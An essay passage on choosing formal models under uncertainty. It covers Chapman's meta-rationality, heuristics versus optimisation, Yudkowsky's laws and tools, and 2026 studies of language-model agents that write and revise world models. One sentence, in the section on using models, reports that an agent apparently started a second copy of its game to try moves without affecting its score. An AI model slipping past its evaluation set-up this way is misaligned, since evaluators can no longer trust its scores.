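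In *The probability of green cheese*, Chapman imagines an astronomer whose colleague has seen an odd explosion in a small lunar crater and emails to ask for a spectrometer reading. A spectrometer measures how brightly an object shines at each wavelength, and software compares the result with a database of materials. The software reports green cheese, with probability 0.9837.

The astronomer does not believe it. She remembers somebody cleaned the telescope that day, and wonders whether a crumb from a cheese sandwich fell on a lens. But it would be odd for that to happen on the same day as the urgent email. Then she realises it is April Fools' Day, so a member of her team has probably altered the software and recruited the colleague, and cheese on the lens now seems unlikely too. She then recalls a radio interview in which a spokesperson for the Chinese space agency promised Western scientists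 a "special surprise". Perhaps the agency has exploded a cheese bomb in the crater as a joke, and the reading is right.

The astronomer's list of things that could have produced the reading changes, while the spectrum and the matching algorithm stay the same. The software's figure depends on the assumptions that nothing was in the way of the light and that nobody had tampered with the program. Chapman argues that no one can list in advance all the ways such assumptions might fail.

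A Bayesian can account for much of this. Suppose the astronomer initially gives probability one in a billion to cheese in the crater, one in 100,000 to cheese on the lens, and one in 10,000 to a prank, and that each would make the reading almost certain. If these are the only explanations, Bayes' rule gives about 91% to the prank, 9% to the lens, and less than one in 100,000 to the crater. Chapman objects that nobody could estimate the chance of a crumb on the lens. Even large errors in these numbers would leave the crater very unlikely, but they could change whether the prank or the crumb is more likely. But the astronomer could not have used Bayes' rule to think of the cleaner's lunch or the date.

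In *Matters of Degree*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) describes a similar gap in forecasting. Weather forecasters simulate many possible futures, count how often it rains on Sunday, and treat that frequency as a degree of belief. Recht complains that people move between frequencies and degrees of belief as if formal rules covered the step. The astronomer would do the same if she adopted 0.9837 as her own belief.

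In his June 2026 essay *Probability theory, understood meta-rationally*, Chapman advises asking how and why to use probability in a given case, and whether another approach to uncertainty would work better. In *Meta-rational practices*, Chapman (2024) gives an example where a different formalism might work better. Epidemiologists have a quantitative model of a new disease, but it leaves out growing religious opposition to the countermeasures. Nobody can put a meaningful number on how strong the opposition will become, so the model cannot make the predictions they built it for. They might still turn it into a qualitative model that helps them decide what to do.

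The astronomer compares the reading with what she believes about lenses, colleagues and space agencies, never with the crater itself. Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) argues more generally that people can only compare models with other models, because there is no "ground truth" to compare them with. In its example, a couple argue about sunscreen. Bob cites studies of skin cancer, and Alice cites people she knew who tanned and later died of it. Beneath these arguments, Alice's model includes the belief that Bob would listen if he cared about her, and Bob's includes a nearly religious conviction that the sun is good. Observations can still count against a model, but only through other models that seem reasonable. The essay therefore recommends software that lets people write models in different formal languages and translate between them.

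This is partly right, because even recording the alternating device's output as 0s and 1s assumes some model of the display. But once the agent has recorded the readings, a predictive check can reject model A without comparing it to a rival model.

### Choosing a web framework

Chapman's most detailed example is an ordinary engineering decision, his choice of new software for his websites in 2020 (Chapman, 2026, *Choosing a web framework, meta-rationally*). He was choosing a web framework, which is a reusable program that retrieves data, transforms it and assembles it into pages. Picking the wrong one usually means starting again.

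He began with a spreadsheet of 71 features, each marked as something the framework must, should or may provide. He could have scored every framework on every feature, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results. He had once chosen a car with a similar spreadsheet, and the answer "popped right out". This time there were dozens of candidates, and filling in the table would have been a huge job. Some entries also had no clear answer. For example, a framework might offer site search that finds only exact matches to page titles.

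So he looked for faults serious enough to rule out a framework on their own, such as frequent security failures, constant redesigns, or a dysfunctional community of developers. This left a handful of frameworks. He ruled out Drupal, which he was already using, because its new version required a complete rebuild, its makers now intended it for large organisations, and key developers had left after disputes. He admits that many in the Drupal community might disagree with his view of it. He could not have scored the community's health from 1 to 10, but he thought it too important to leave out.

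The last two candidates, Django and Rails, were equally good technically, and he chose Django partly for aesthetic reasons. After a lot of work, he found signs that this might have been a mistake, but he stayed with Django and now thinks he was right.

His advice carries over to choosing a formal model. An agent should rule out as many options as it can with as little work as it can. If the patrol's officers know that smugglers post lookouts, for instance, that rules out every model in which landings don't depend on the patrol, and nobody needs to calculate a Bayes factor. The agent should interpret claims relative to its purpose, as with the site search, and move back and forth between the details and the overall aim, since it needs each to make sense of the other. It should try small experiments and decide how much effort each is worth. It should also use a formal method only where the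 method's conditions hold, and notice when a choice is about to become too hard to reverse.

This is one case, which Chapman chose and graded himself. It was also easy, because he already had working websites and knew what he wanted from them. He says a chatbot might now give good advice on a project this simple.

### When simple rules beat fuller models

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton have better evidence that a fuller model can be the wrong choice. They call a rule *ecologically rational* if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Their 2009 paper *Homo Heuristicus* explains why a rule that ignores information can predict better than one that uses it all. The expected squared error of an estimate is

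bias² + variance

where bias is the amount by which the estimate is wrong on average, and variance measures how much it jumps about from one sample to another. Adding parameters to a model usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

Suppose the chance of a north landing is 0.6. An agent that ignores the record and always estimates 0.5 has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, so its squared error is 0.01. An agent that uses the observed frequency has no bias, but its variance after *n* nights is 0.24/*n*. After ten nights its expected squared error is 0.024, more than twice the first agent's. The second agent needs 25 nights to do better than the first. If the true chance were 0.52, it would need 625 nights.

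Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this on 20 sets of real data in 1999. The task was to pick which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two cities had more people. Their simple rule used clues in order of reliability and stopped at the first one that distinguished the pair. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, got slightly more of the known cases right, 77% against 75%. On new cases the simple rule did better, with 71% against 68%.

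The most famous result of this kind comes from finance. An investor using Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculates the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and risk. For 25 assets, this requires 350 estimates. An equal-weight investor needs no estimates and puts 1/25 of the money in each asset.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) used seven sets of market data to compare equal weighting with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several extensions designed to reduce estimation error. In the main tests, each model chose each month's portfolio using data from the previous 120 months. None of the 14 consistently beat equal weighting on any of three measures, including the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation.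 For US industry sectors, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.38 when it used the whole record in hindsight, but 0.08 when it used only earlier data, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting.

They also calculated that, with figures typical of US shares, the method would need about 3,000 months of data to win with 25 assets and 6,000 months with 50, or 250 and 500 years. It needs so much because average returns are very hard to estimate. If a share's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an estimate of their average from ten years of data has a standard error of about 6 points, as large as the whole advantage investors usually expect from shares.

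Later researchers blamed the inputs more than the method. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that nobody should estimate expected returns from such short windows. When they used longer records, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) found that the original tests favoured equal weighting because they focused on portfolios with extreme trading and high estimation risk. Kirby and Ostdiek's own low-turnover methods beat equal weighting even after high trading costs. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) combined equal weights with the output of more elaborate models, and the combinations beat equal weighting in most of their tests.

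A mixture works for the patrol too. Suppose the agent adds 24 imaginary nights to the record, half of them north, which is the same as starting with a particular prior centred on 0.5. After ten real nights, its expected squared error is about 0.007, lower than if it always said 0.5 or used the raw frequency. Equal weighting is therefore better evidence against careless optimisation than against optimisation in general. The agent still had to decide how many imaginary nights to add, and the raw frequency would have been slightly better if the true chance had been 0.7.

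### Laws and tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives the main reply to this approach in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). He says critics interpret a statement about the best possible answer as an instruction to use one method everywhere.

His main example is a maze. Every maze has a shortest path, whether or not anybody inside can find it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left wall, which works if walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the owner truthfully says that the next right turn is on the shortest path, the walker should still turn left, because a single exception could leave them circling a detached block of walls forever. The idea of a shortest path is still useful because it shows that there is room for improvement, which might inspire somebody to write an app that maps the maze.

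Engineers use the Carnot cycle in the same way. Nobody can build this ideal engine, but no heat engine can be more efficient, and comparing a real engine with it shows where to look for losses. Yudkowsky thinks Bayesian updating is a law of this kind. It is a theorem that no other way of updating, whatever its origin, has a higher expected score. For example, after one north landing, the probability of the Habit model was 0.58. An agent that reported 0.7 instead would raise its expected log loss from 0.68 to 0.71. LessWrong's *Law-Thinking* points out that someone can also use Bayes' theorem as a tool without treating it as a standard for judging other methods.

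Much of the evidence for simple rules is compatible with this view. The bias-variance decomposition is itself a law, and it explains when ignoring data will help.

Yudkowsky concedes to the other side that some people mistake their favourite method for the ideal, or send a person in a wheelchair down the shortest path when it includes stairs. Others assume that mortgage-backed securities fail independently because this makes the mathematics neater, and their firm collapses as a result. He recommends being able to think in both ways, depending on the context. He also expects a law-minded thinker to suspect that there are laws about when to use each method, even without knowing them.

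An agent would need those unknown laws to choose a frame. The calculation that favoured 0.58 over 0.7 assumed that Habit and Coin were the only possibilities. Likewise, the shortest path through a maze is defined relative to an ontology of walls and corridors, and Yudkowsky imagines a critic asking what happens when a helicopter flies over it. Solomonoff's prior is the best-known attempt at a law that covers every ontology, but Leike and Hutter showed that the actions it recommends can depend entirely on the choice of universal machine.

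Yudkowsky's essay grew out of an online exchange in which Chapman said that the distinction between an ideal and usable advice might be key. He suggested that the real disagreement could be about whether it is good to have an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle. The philosopher Daniel Greco, in *Humility and Complexity* (2025), doubts that such an ideal is much help. If human beliefs are nothing like a vast set of probabilities, people may learn as little from a theory of how to update such a set perfectly as the designer of a rigid aeroplane learns from the flapping of birds' wings.

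Greco nevertheless defends probability. Dennett's robots reasoned with plain true-or-false beliefs and failed too, so everyone has to explain how an agent selects a manageable problem. Once the agent has selected one, Greco sees no reason why it should not use probabilities to solve it. He concedes that decision theory covers only the solving. No formal method determines which small world an agent should construct or when to revise it, and he takes open-mindedness to be the willingness to revise it.

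### Programming and auditing judgement

An engineer could object that such judgement is no use for building an agent. Chapman says there can be no technical manual for meta-rationality, because any definite method for it would count as rationality. A programmer cannot turn "What does the situation need?" into code, and an auditor cannot check whether an agent has complied with it. The auditor could check whether an agent switched models at a Bayes factor of 20, even though that may be a bad rule.

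Chapman's partial answer is that people can usually explain individual judgements clearly afterwards, and he regards "taste" and "intuition" as excuses for avoiding that hard work. Readers can inspect and dispute his reasons for dropping Drupal, for example. But a later explanation may not describe what produced the choice, and it does not show that the person would choose well next time. DeMiguel and his colleagues fixed their rules first and scored them on later returns. Auditors could test judgement similarly, by having people or agents record their choice of model and their predictions in advance, over many cases. That would measure how reliable the judgement is without requiring anyone to formalise it.

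The objection about programming is weaker. Chapman uses "system" to mean rules that would fit in a book and that a person could consciously follow. A program with billions of learned parameters is not a system in this sense, so a machine might learn good judgement even if no rulebook could capture it. But such a machine would be no easier to audit than a person, and it might be harder.

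## Have a learned system write a model for each situation

Language models have learned a great deal about which considerations matter in which situations, though nobody has written that knowledge down as rules. They are less dependable at combining many pieces of evidence consistently. Probabilistic inference combines evidence coherently, but only over the variables in its model. Wong and colleagues propose having a language model write a small probabilistic model for each situation, then using a standard algorithm to draw inferences from it. How the language model judges relevance stays hidden, but anyone can read the model it writes.

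This could also fill a gap in the earlier approaches. An agent with two wrong models of the alternating device can discover that both fail, but somebody then has to think of model C, which a language model can suggest.

### From a story to a program

In place of everything a reasoner knows, *K*, the system uses only this small model, *M*. For a problem τ, it relies on the approximation

P(answer | *M*) ≈ P(answer | τ, *K*)

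Wong and colleagues call any system that works this way a *Model Synthesis Architecture*. Their version uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B and has five stages. In one of their stories, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which weakens Kay from then on.

The language model first translates each observation and question into code. The sentence about Kay becomes a condition that the finished program must satisfy. The translated code calls functions that do not exist yet, such as one that determines whether an athlete pulled a muscle in a given match.

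Next, the language model writes relevant background knowledge in English, such as that athletes differ in strength and stronger ones tend to try harder, or that few people strain a muscle in any one match but those who do will pull less hard later. It also produces a dependency graph, which lists the variables and what each depends on. How hard Kay pulls, for example, depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury. Wong and colleagues added the graph because it made the programs follow the English text more closely.

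In the fourth stage, the language model writes the program itself and defines the missing functions. For Kay's tournament, it gave every athlete a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in each match and cut an injured athlete's pull to 70%.

The system then answers the questions with an inference algorithm called rejection sampling, which runs the program many times with random draws, discards every run that contradicts the observations, and estimates the answers from the remaining runs. This is slow when the observations are unusual, because most runs are discarded. For example, Kay's injury alone eliminates about 19 runs in 20.

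The language model can write several candidates, and the system has to choose among them. Wong and colleagues describe the ideal choice as

*M*\* = argmax over *i* of Φ(*M*ᵢ, τ)

where Φ scores how useful candidate *M*ᵢ would be for the problem τ. It could, for example, weigh the expected accuracy of a model's answers against the cost of computing them. The scores in the actual system measured much less. The same language model rated eight versions of the background text and graph, using examples as a guide. The system sampled only one translation of the story, and it accepted the first program that ran and returned answers. None of these scores compares a model's predictions with what happened.

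Nobody checks the numbers the language model writes, either. If injury cuts Kay's pull to 70%, Kay needs to be about 43% stronger than an opponent who makes the same effort. If the language model had written 90%, an 11% advantage would be enough, and the inference would be just as coherent.

### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested whether people reason as if they had built such models. They wrote short stories about tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and asked eight questions about each. Three were about athletes' strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match. Participants marked five answers to each question on a scale, which let them show how uncertain they were.

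In the first experiment, with 78 participants, the stories explained how strength and effort determine the results. In the second, 80 participants read about the same tournaments, but the stories only named the factors, so participants had to work out how they combine. The third experiment used nine stories and 20 participants. Each story included a comment that someone in an earlier group had made up, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink.

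The researchers compared the system with Llama answering on its own, either directly or after reasoning step by step, and in the first two experiments also with models they had written by hand. In all three experiments, the system's average answers correlated well with people's, generally about as well as the answers of two random halves of the participants correlated with each other. Llama alone usually matched people less closely, especially in the third experiment, though it did about as well as the full system on the biathlon.

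One canoeing story shows a typical difference between people's judgments and those of Llama without an explicit model. Athlete A was often on teams that beat C's teams, but lost to C once. People still judged C to be weaker than average. Llama rated C as particularly strong after the single upset and predicted that C would win the next race against A. An explicit model can attribute the upset to low effort in that race.

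These results show that a learned system can build models of everyday situations that lead to roughly the conclusions people reach. The experiments scored resemblance to people, so they don't show whether the conclusions are accurate. The human answers were noisy. For the third experiment, Wong and colleagues chose nine comments from 81, keeping ones about one athlete and one event or trait and dropping general ones, such as that it was raining. They expect newer reasoning models to do better on these tasks, but also to write better formal models.

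### Programs that agents repair as they play

Wong and colleagues' system writes a model once and never revises it, but an agent that acts can compare its model with what happens next. Several researchers have tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Players score higher by completing levels in fewer actions, measured against people playing for the first time. In March 2026, frontier AI systems scored below 1%.

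*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes a coding agent that writes its *world model*, a model of how the environment responds to actions, as a Python program. A verifier replays the agent's past moves through the program and checks that it reproduces every recorded screen. The agent searches for a plan inside the program, and another helper carries out the plan one action at a time, stopping as soon as the game departs from the prediction. The agent also receives regular prompts to simplify its program, which matters because a program that only stored every past screen would pass the replay test but predict nothing new.

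With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. With GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and scored 41%. Performance varied a lot between games. In one, the agent using GPT-5.5 cleared three levels in 61 actions, then spent 1,325 on the fourth without clearing it. In another, it took 1,586 actions and never got past the first level, although the agent using GPT-5.4 cleared four levels of the same game.

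Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong or overly specific model, then keeps refining it and planning within it instead of looking for alternatives. He did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because an agent can patch a wrong program with special cases until it passes every replay test. He proposes having the agent keep several models and choose actions that could disprove the current one.

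A follow-up in July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tested how much each part of the design contributes by comparing four agents that could all write and run code. The first kept its world model as ordinary text, the second also had to maintain an executable version, the third was also prompted to simplify that version, and the fourth also had replay tests. With GPT-5.5, the text agent outscored the one that added only an executable model. The agent with all three additions always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used much more computation. Switching to a better language model often improved the score more than changing the design. With the newer GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort setting, even the text agent completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. These games were already public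 when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-sol, so its training data may have included them.

In *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and Banner, 2026), a team of agents sharing one executable world model scored 38%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) simplified this design to a single agent with a page of instructions for building and testing a world model. With GPT-5.5, this agent scored 50%, while one with simpler instructions to test hypotheses scored 42%. Replacing the first agent's memory system with plain text files lowered its score by 12 points. Switching to GPT-5.6-sol raised its score to 85%. The surrounding software made a bigger difference than the change of model, since GPT-5.6-sol scored about 13% on the same games without it, in a separate test with a different budget.

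Later language models have needed less help. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on semi-private games in September, using a standard set-up that lets a language model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with a special test set-up. In games with simple, fixed rules, a capable language model can evidently do well without having to write its world model as a program.

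### A population of rival causal models

Formal models made a bigger difference in simulated science experiments, where an agent has to predict quantities. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent maintains several *structural causal models* at once. Each consists of a graph showing which variables affect which others, and an equation for each variable. In every round, the agent looks for an experiment for which its models make different predictions, and records those predictions before running the experiment. It then describes in words what each model got wrong and edits the model to fix it. It can add or remove a causal link or a hidden variable, change an equation, or adjust a parameter, and it prefers the smallest edit that works. It discards any edited model that contradicts earlier evidence.

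In one simulated world, the agent had to work out an unfamiliar force law. By round 9, it had modeled the force as weakening in proportion to distance. This model overpredicted the force at medium distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that made the force fade faster. By round 59, it had also corrected the force at very short distances and recovered the true law.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 physical worlds from the benchmark DiscoverPhysics. With GPT-5.5, a single run solved a world 56% of the time, compared with 7% for the benchmark's own agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the method also inferred the complete structure of a gene network in 77% of cases, compared with 19% for the benchmark's agent. In each of 14 materials-design tasks, it found the highest proportion of suitable materials, though that proportion ranged from 5% to 76%.

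They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered in the physics worlds.

| Version, using GPT-5.5 | Score for explaining the law | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, six models | 75% | 0.0003 |
| One model instead of six | 63% | 0.007 |
| Free rewriting instead of specific edits | 71% | 0.0005 |
| Hypotheses in text instead of causal models | 48% | 0.08 |
| Random experiments | 47% | 0.1 |
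| Benchmark's own agent | 52% | 0.03 |

Keeping competing models helped, but four did as well as six or eight. Choosing experiments to distinguish between them mattered more. With random experiments, the method did slightly worse than the benchmark's own agent, despite keeping six causal models. Replacing the causal models with text hurt performance almost as much, although text had worked well in Rodionov's games. This is probably because an agent can describe the rule of a grid game exactly in words, whereas "the force fades with distance" doesn't predict a number that an experiment could contradict.

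All these worlds were simulations. Zhao and colleagues leave real laboratories, with noisy measurements and expensive experiments, to future work.

### Rules that an agent can retire

*EvoBelief* builds a world model out of separate rules instead of whole causal models. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, write each rule in the form

*C* and *A* ⇒ *Y*

meaning that if condition *C* holds and the agent does *A*, it will observe *Y*. The agent proposes a rule when an outcome surprises it, or when it needs to know something before deciding what to do. The event that prompted the rule does not count as evidence for it. The rule has to succeed in enough separate tests, in different episodes and with different objects, before it can influence a prediction or plan. If counterexamples appear, the agent restricts the rule to the cases that the evidence still supports. It stops using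 a rule that no longer has enough support, but can restore it later, and retires a rule for good if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support at all.

In a simulated household, for instance, an agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. A version of the agent that could not use learned rules tried to cool the mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge. Nothing happened, and it did not recover before reaching its limit of 50 decisions. The EvoBelief agent had learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that it must be standing at the open fridge to cool something. It walked there first and finished the task in ten decisions.

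The rules raised the success rate on 134 household tasks from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. The gains shrank to 11 and 22 points when the agents could also look up their past experience, which partly serves the same purpose as the rules.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the right model changes, using a grid world with a locked door and three keys. After 20 of 40 episodes, they secretly changed which key worked. In one version of the task, the EvoBelief agent succeeded in 62% of episodes before the change and 95% after it, while the agent without learned rules never succeeded. When the old rule failed, the EvoBelief agent retired it and established a replacement through new experiments. The agent still did well when the researchers shuffled the names of all the colours and rooms, so it was not relying on the language model's associations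 with those words. Without deliberate experiments, it did no better than an agent with no learned rules, because it had no other way to collect enough independent evidence.

In a harder test, the agent had to measure crystals, work out a quantitative law, and use it to set a reactor. It completed 10 of 12 standard problems and 7 of 12 difficult ones, and none of the other methods completed any.

Counting successes and counterexamples works in these environments because an action usually has the same result each time. If the patrol's smugglers landed at the north dock 70% of the time, a rule that they always land there would keep gaining both support and counterexamples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests.

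### Having a model and using it

An agent can have an accurate world model and get little benefit from it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models that can process images the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included grid puzzles, navigation and controlling a robot arm. The simulator for these tasks was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

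Many agents rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 ran a simulation in 21% of these tasks, and never did so on a separate set of questions about images, for which the simulator was a video generator. Llama 4 Maverick ran simulations in nearly every task, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Average success fell for six of the nine language models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for the other two. One exception was a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake, on which GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task.

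Since the predictions were accurate, the agents must have been using them badly. They often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. On the image questions, many used the simulator only to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the generated video could still look plausible and reinforce the mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them with the evidence, which is close to what EvoSCM does.

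The newest language model in this January study was GPT-5, and later agents may be better at using simulations. Some have sought them out. While auditing older runs, Rodionov found that one agent using GPT-5.4 had apparently started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves without affecting its score.

### Variables that nobody proposes

Inference can only cover variables that are in the model. If the language model writes a patrol model with docks, tides and weekends but no lookouts, the resulting program will never assign a probability to lookouts, however many landings are in the data. Having the same language model score the candidates does not solve this, since it may overlook the same variable again.

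Generating more drafts helps only if the drafts differ. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of including the lookouts, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will include them. But if the language model tends to describe smuggling in terms of weather and geography, all eight may leave the lookouts out.

Wong and colleagues saw signs of such habits. Their system tended to copy the example models in its prompt. It could rearrange their parts to fit a new sport but struggled to invent a new kind of part. The researchers had to add an example showing how to represent the order of events before it could interpret comments such as one saying that an athlete was fast until he rolled his ankle in the fourth match. Its models also varied too little. The experiments hardly tested whether the system could think of a missing cause, because the stories named the main factors and the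 comments supplied the new ones.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit. They ran their method five times in each of the 22 physical worlds. With GPT-5.5, a single run solved a world 56% of the time. If all the worlds had been equally hard, at least one of the five runs would have solved about 98% of them, but only 14 (64%) were solved. The other eight may need more experiments, but we would also expect this pattern if the language model never proposed the right kind of law for them.

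The quality of the proposals matters. Without the method, Qwen3.6, a smaller language model, solved none of the 22 worlds in five attempts. It solved eight using causal models it had developed itself and 14 using models that GPT-5.6-sol had developed, so it could evidently use better models than it could write.

The researchers also decide much about the models in advance. All of EvoSCM's rival models share the same list of observable variables, and none may contain a causal loop. EvoBelief's rules all have the same form, and Wong and colleagues' system always writes a probabilistic program. The language model chooses the contents of each formal model and part of its ontology, but not its formalism.

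An unexpected result can show that something is missing even when no candidate model explains it, and EvoBelief uses such results to prompt new rules. But the agent sees such a result only if it takes an action that produces it. Ba's overconfident artist never takes that action, and a language model that also overestimates his talent would not suggest the experiment that could correct the error.

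These systems are good evidence that a machine can pick out what matters in an ordinary situation. If that is what judging relevance means, they count against the conclusion some philosophers have drawn from the wide frame problem, that no machine could do it. They don't refute Chapman's narrower claim that nobody can write down a definite method for such judgements. Wong and colleagues specified the stages of their system explicitly, but left the judgement of relevance to a language model. They also didn't find a general answer to Fodor's question about when to stop thinking, and instead had their system stop at eight drafts.

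## Do AI agents notice that their model is of the wrong kind?

An agent replaces a wrong model only if something prompts it to look for another. If agents reliably notice when a model doesn't fit, designers can leave it to them to switch models. Otherwise, designers need safeguards that work when the agent notices nothing, such as a separate program that checks the agent's predictions. Ba's theorem shows that some wrong models fit everything the agent observes, and no agent could notice that those models are wrong. The studies below test agents on an easier problem, in which agents can find evidence against a wrong model if they look for it.

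An agent that keeps betting on 0 against the alternating device could be failing in any of three ways. It may not *detect* the misfit because it never counts how often the readings change. It may see that the readings change far more often than model A predicts, but not *imagine* any model other than another fixed probability of a 1. Or it may write down the rule that readings alternate but not *act* on it, dismissing the pattern as a coincidence. The agent loses the same amount in each case, so its score doesn't show which failure occurred. Predictive checks help with detection, a better source of candidate models helps with imagination, and a rule that forces a switch helps with action.

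### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of language-model agents in eight scientific domains. Some tasks only required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required it to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contains or how a network of resistors is wired.

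The researchers then labelled the steps in a sample of transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, belief updates and so on, and searched for patterns. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

The 68% is the share of transcripts in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. The 26% is also a share of all transcripts, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise. Agents ignored results most often in routine tasks (82% of transcripts), where this may do little harm. But they still did so in 60% of transcripts for tasks with something hidden, where the agent has little besides its evidence to rely on.

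Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three language models tested, also did the labelling. Its labels agreed with those of human experts about 96% of the time on 25 transcripts, so bias in the labelling is probably not the main problem. The age of the language models matters more. The other two were an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. The labelling would also count an agent as having ignored a result if the agent used it without mentioning it.

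Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents the opening steps of a successful run. One or two steps improved the success rate on routine tasks. When agents had to identify ions or work out the structure of a molecule, they improved only if they received nearly the whole solution.

### Worlds with altered physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 22 simulated worlds on which Zhao and colleagues later tested EvoSCM. Each world obeys unfamiliar laws. For example, one has a force that alternates between attraction and repulsion, and another contains invisible matter. The agent knows that the laws may differ from ours, but not how. It has up to 16 rounds to release test particles, receive noisy measurements of their paths, and fit candidate laws to the data.

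At the end, the agent submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts motion. The agent passes only if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variance in their motion and the explanation scores at least 9 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanation using an expert's scheme.

The researchers gave eleven language models five attempts at each world. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of its attempts and solved half the worlds at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 22% of its attempts and solved 36% of the worlds, although it did much worse when Zhao and colleagues later ran the benchmark's own agent. Four models never passed. The two best models did worst in worlds with hidden structure, such as several kinds of particle or an extra dimension.

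GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations. With more than four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept getting more accurate, but its explanations did not noticeably improve, which someone tracking only prediction error would have missed. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tends to settle on a law early and then refine the parameters.

They also examined 50 runs in which these two agents failed to predict accurately. One of the worlds has three kinds of particle, which respond to the same force with strengths of 1, 3 and −2. All ten runs in this world ended with a law that gave every particle the same strength. GPT-5.5 fitted its law four times in a row, got the same high error each time, and did not try another kind of law. In two runs, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles differed, then discarded the idea as overfitting.

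In the world with invisible matter, the agents never proposed that there were invisible sources. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

The researchers sorted the failed runs by where the agent went wrong.

| What went wrong | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not extract the relevant signal from the data | 1 | 0 |
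| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Drew the wrong inference from the data | 10 | 5 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Had the right idea but wrote faulty code | 8 | 8 |

The table's sorting of runs by cause is unreliable, so it is uncertain whether these agents almost always extracted the signal and then mishandled it, as the table suggests. Opus 4.7 sorted the runs, including its own, and had to pick one main cause for each. When it sorted the same runs using a different list of causes, it attributed 15 of them to not considering the right kind of law, compared with 8 in the table.

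The categories are also hard to separate in principle, because different failures can produce much the same transcript. The agent that measured 6.7 times the expected acceleration recorded the number, so it detected something. It may have called the excess noise because invisible matter never occurred to it, or it may have considered a hidden cause and decided not to pursue it, without writing that down.

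### Noticing without a warning

Few real situations come with a warning that the usual laws may not apply. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such warning in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed the agents in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. The agents could push, throw and hold objects, and build equipment such as a pendulum. Fourteen of the fifteen rooms had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the whole law correctly, including the conditions under which it applies, and supported it with experiments. GPT-6.1-Sol judged the reports.

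GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model when the study appeared in October, made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs. The other eleven language models made none. One of them, Claude Opus 5, also stated the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but never with adequate support. Almost all of Astra's reports were well supported, but most were incomplete. In one, Astra showed that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the force depends on distance.

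In one room, a constant force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten units of time. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both saw the ball start moving again by itself, which was a clear anomaly. Gemini carried on with its plan, while Astra postponed a planned collision test, measured the delay, and worked out the law.

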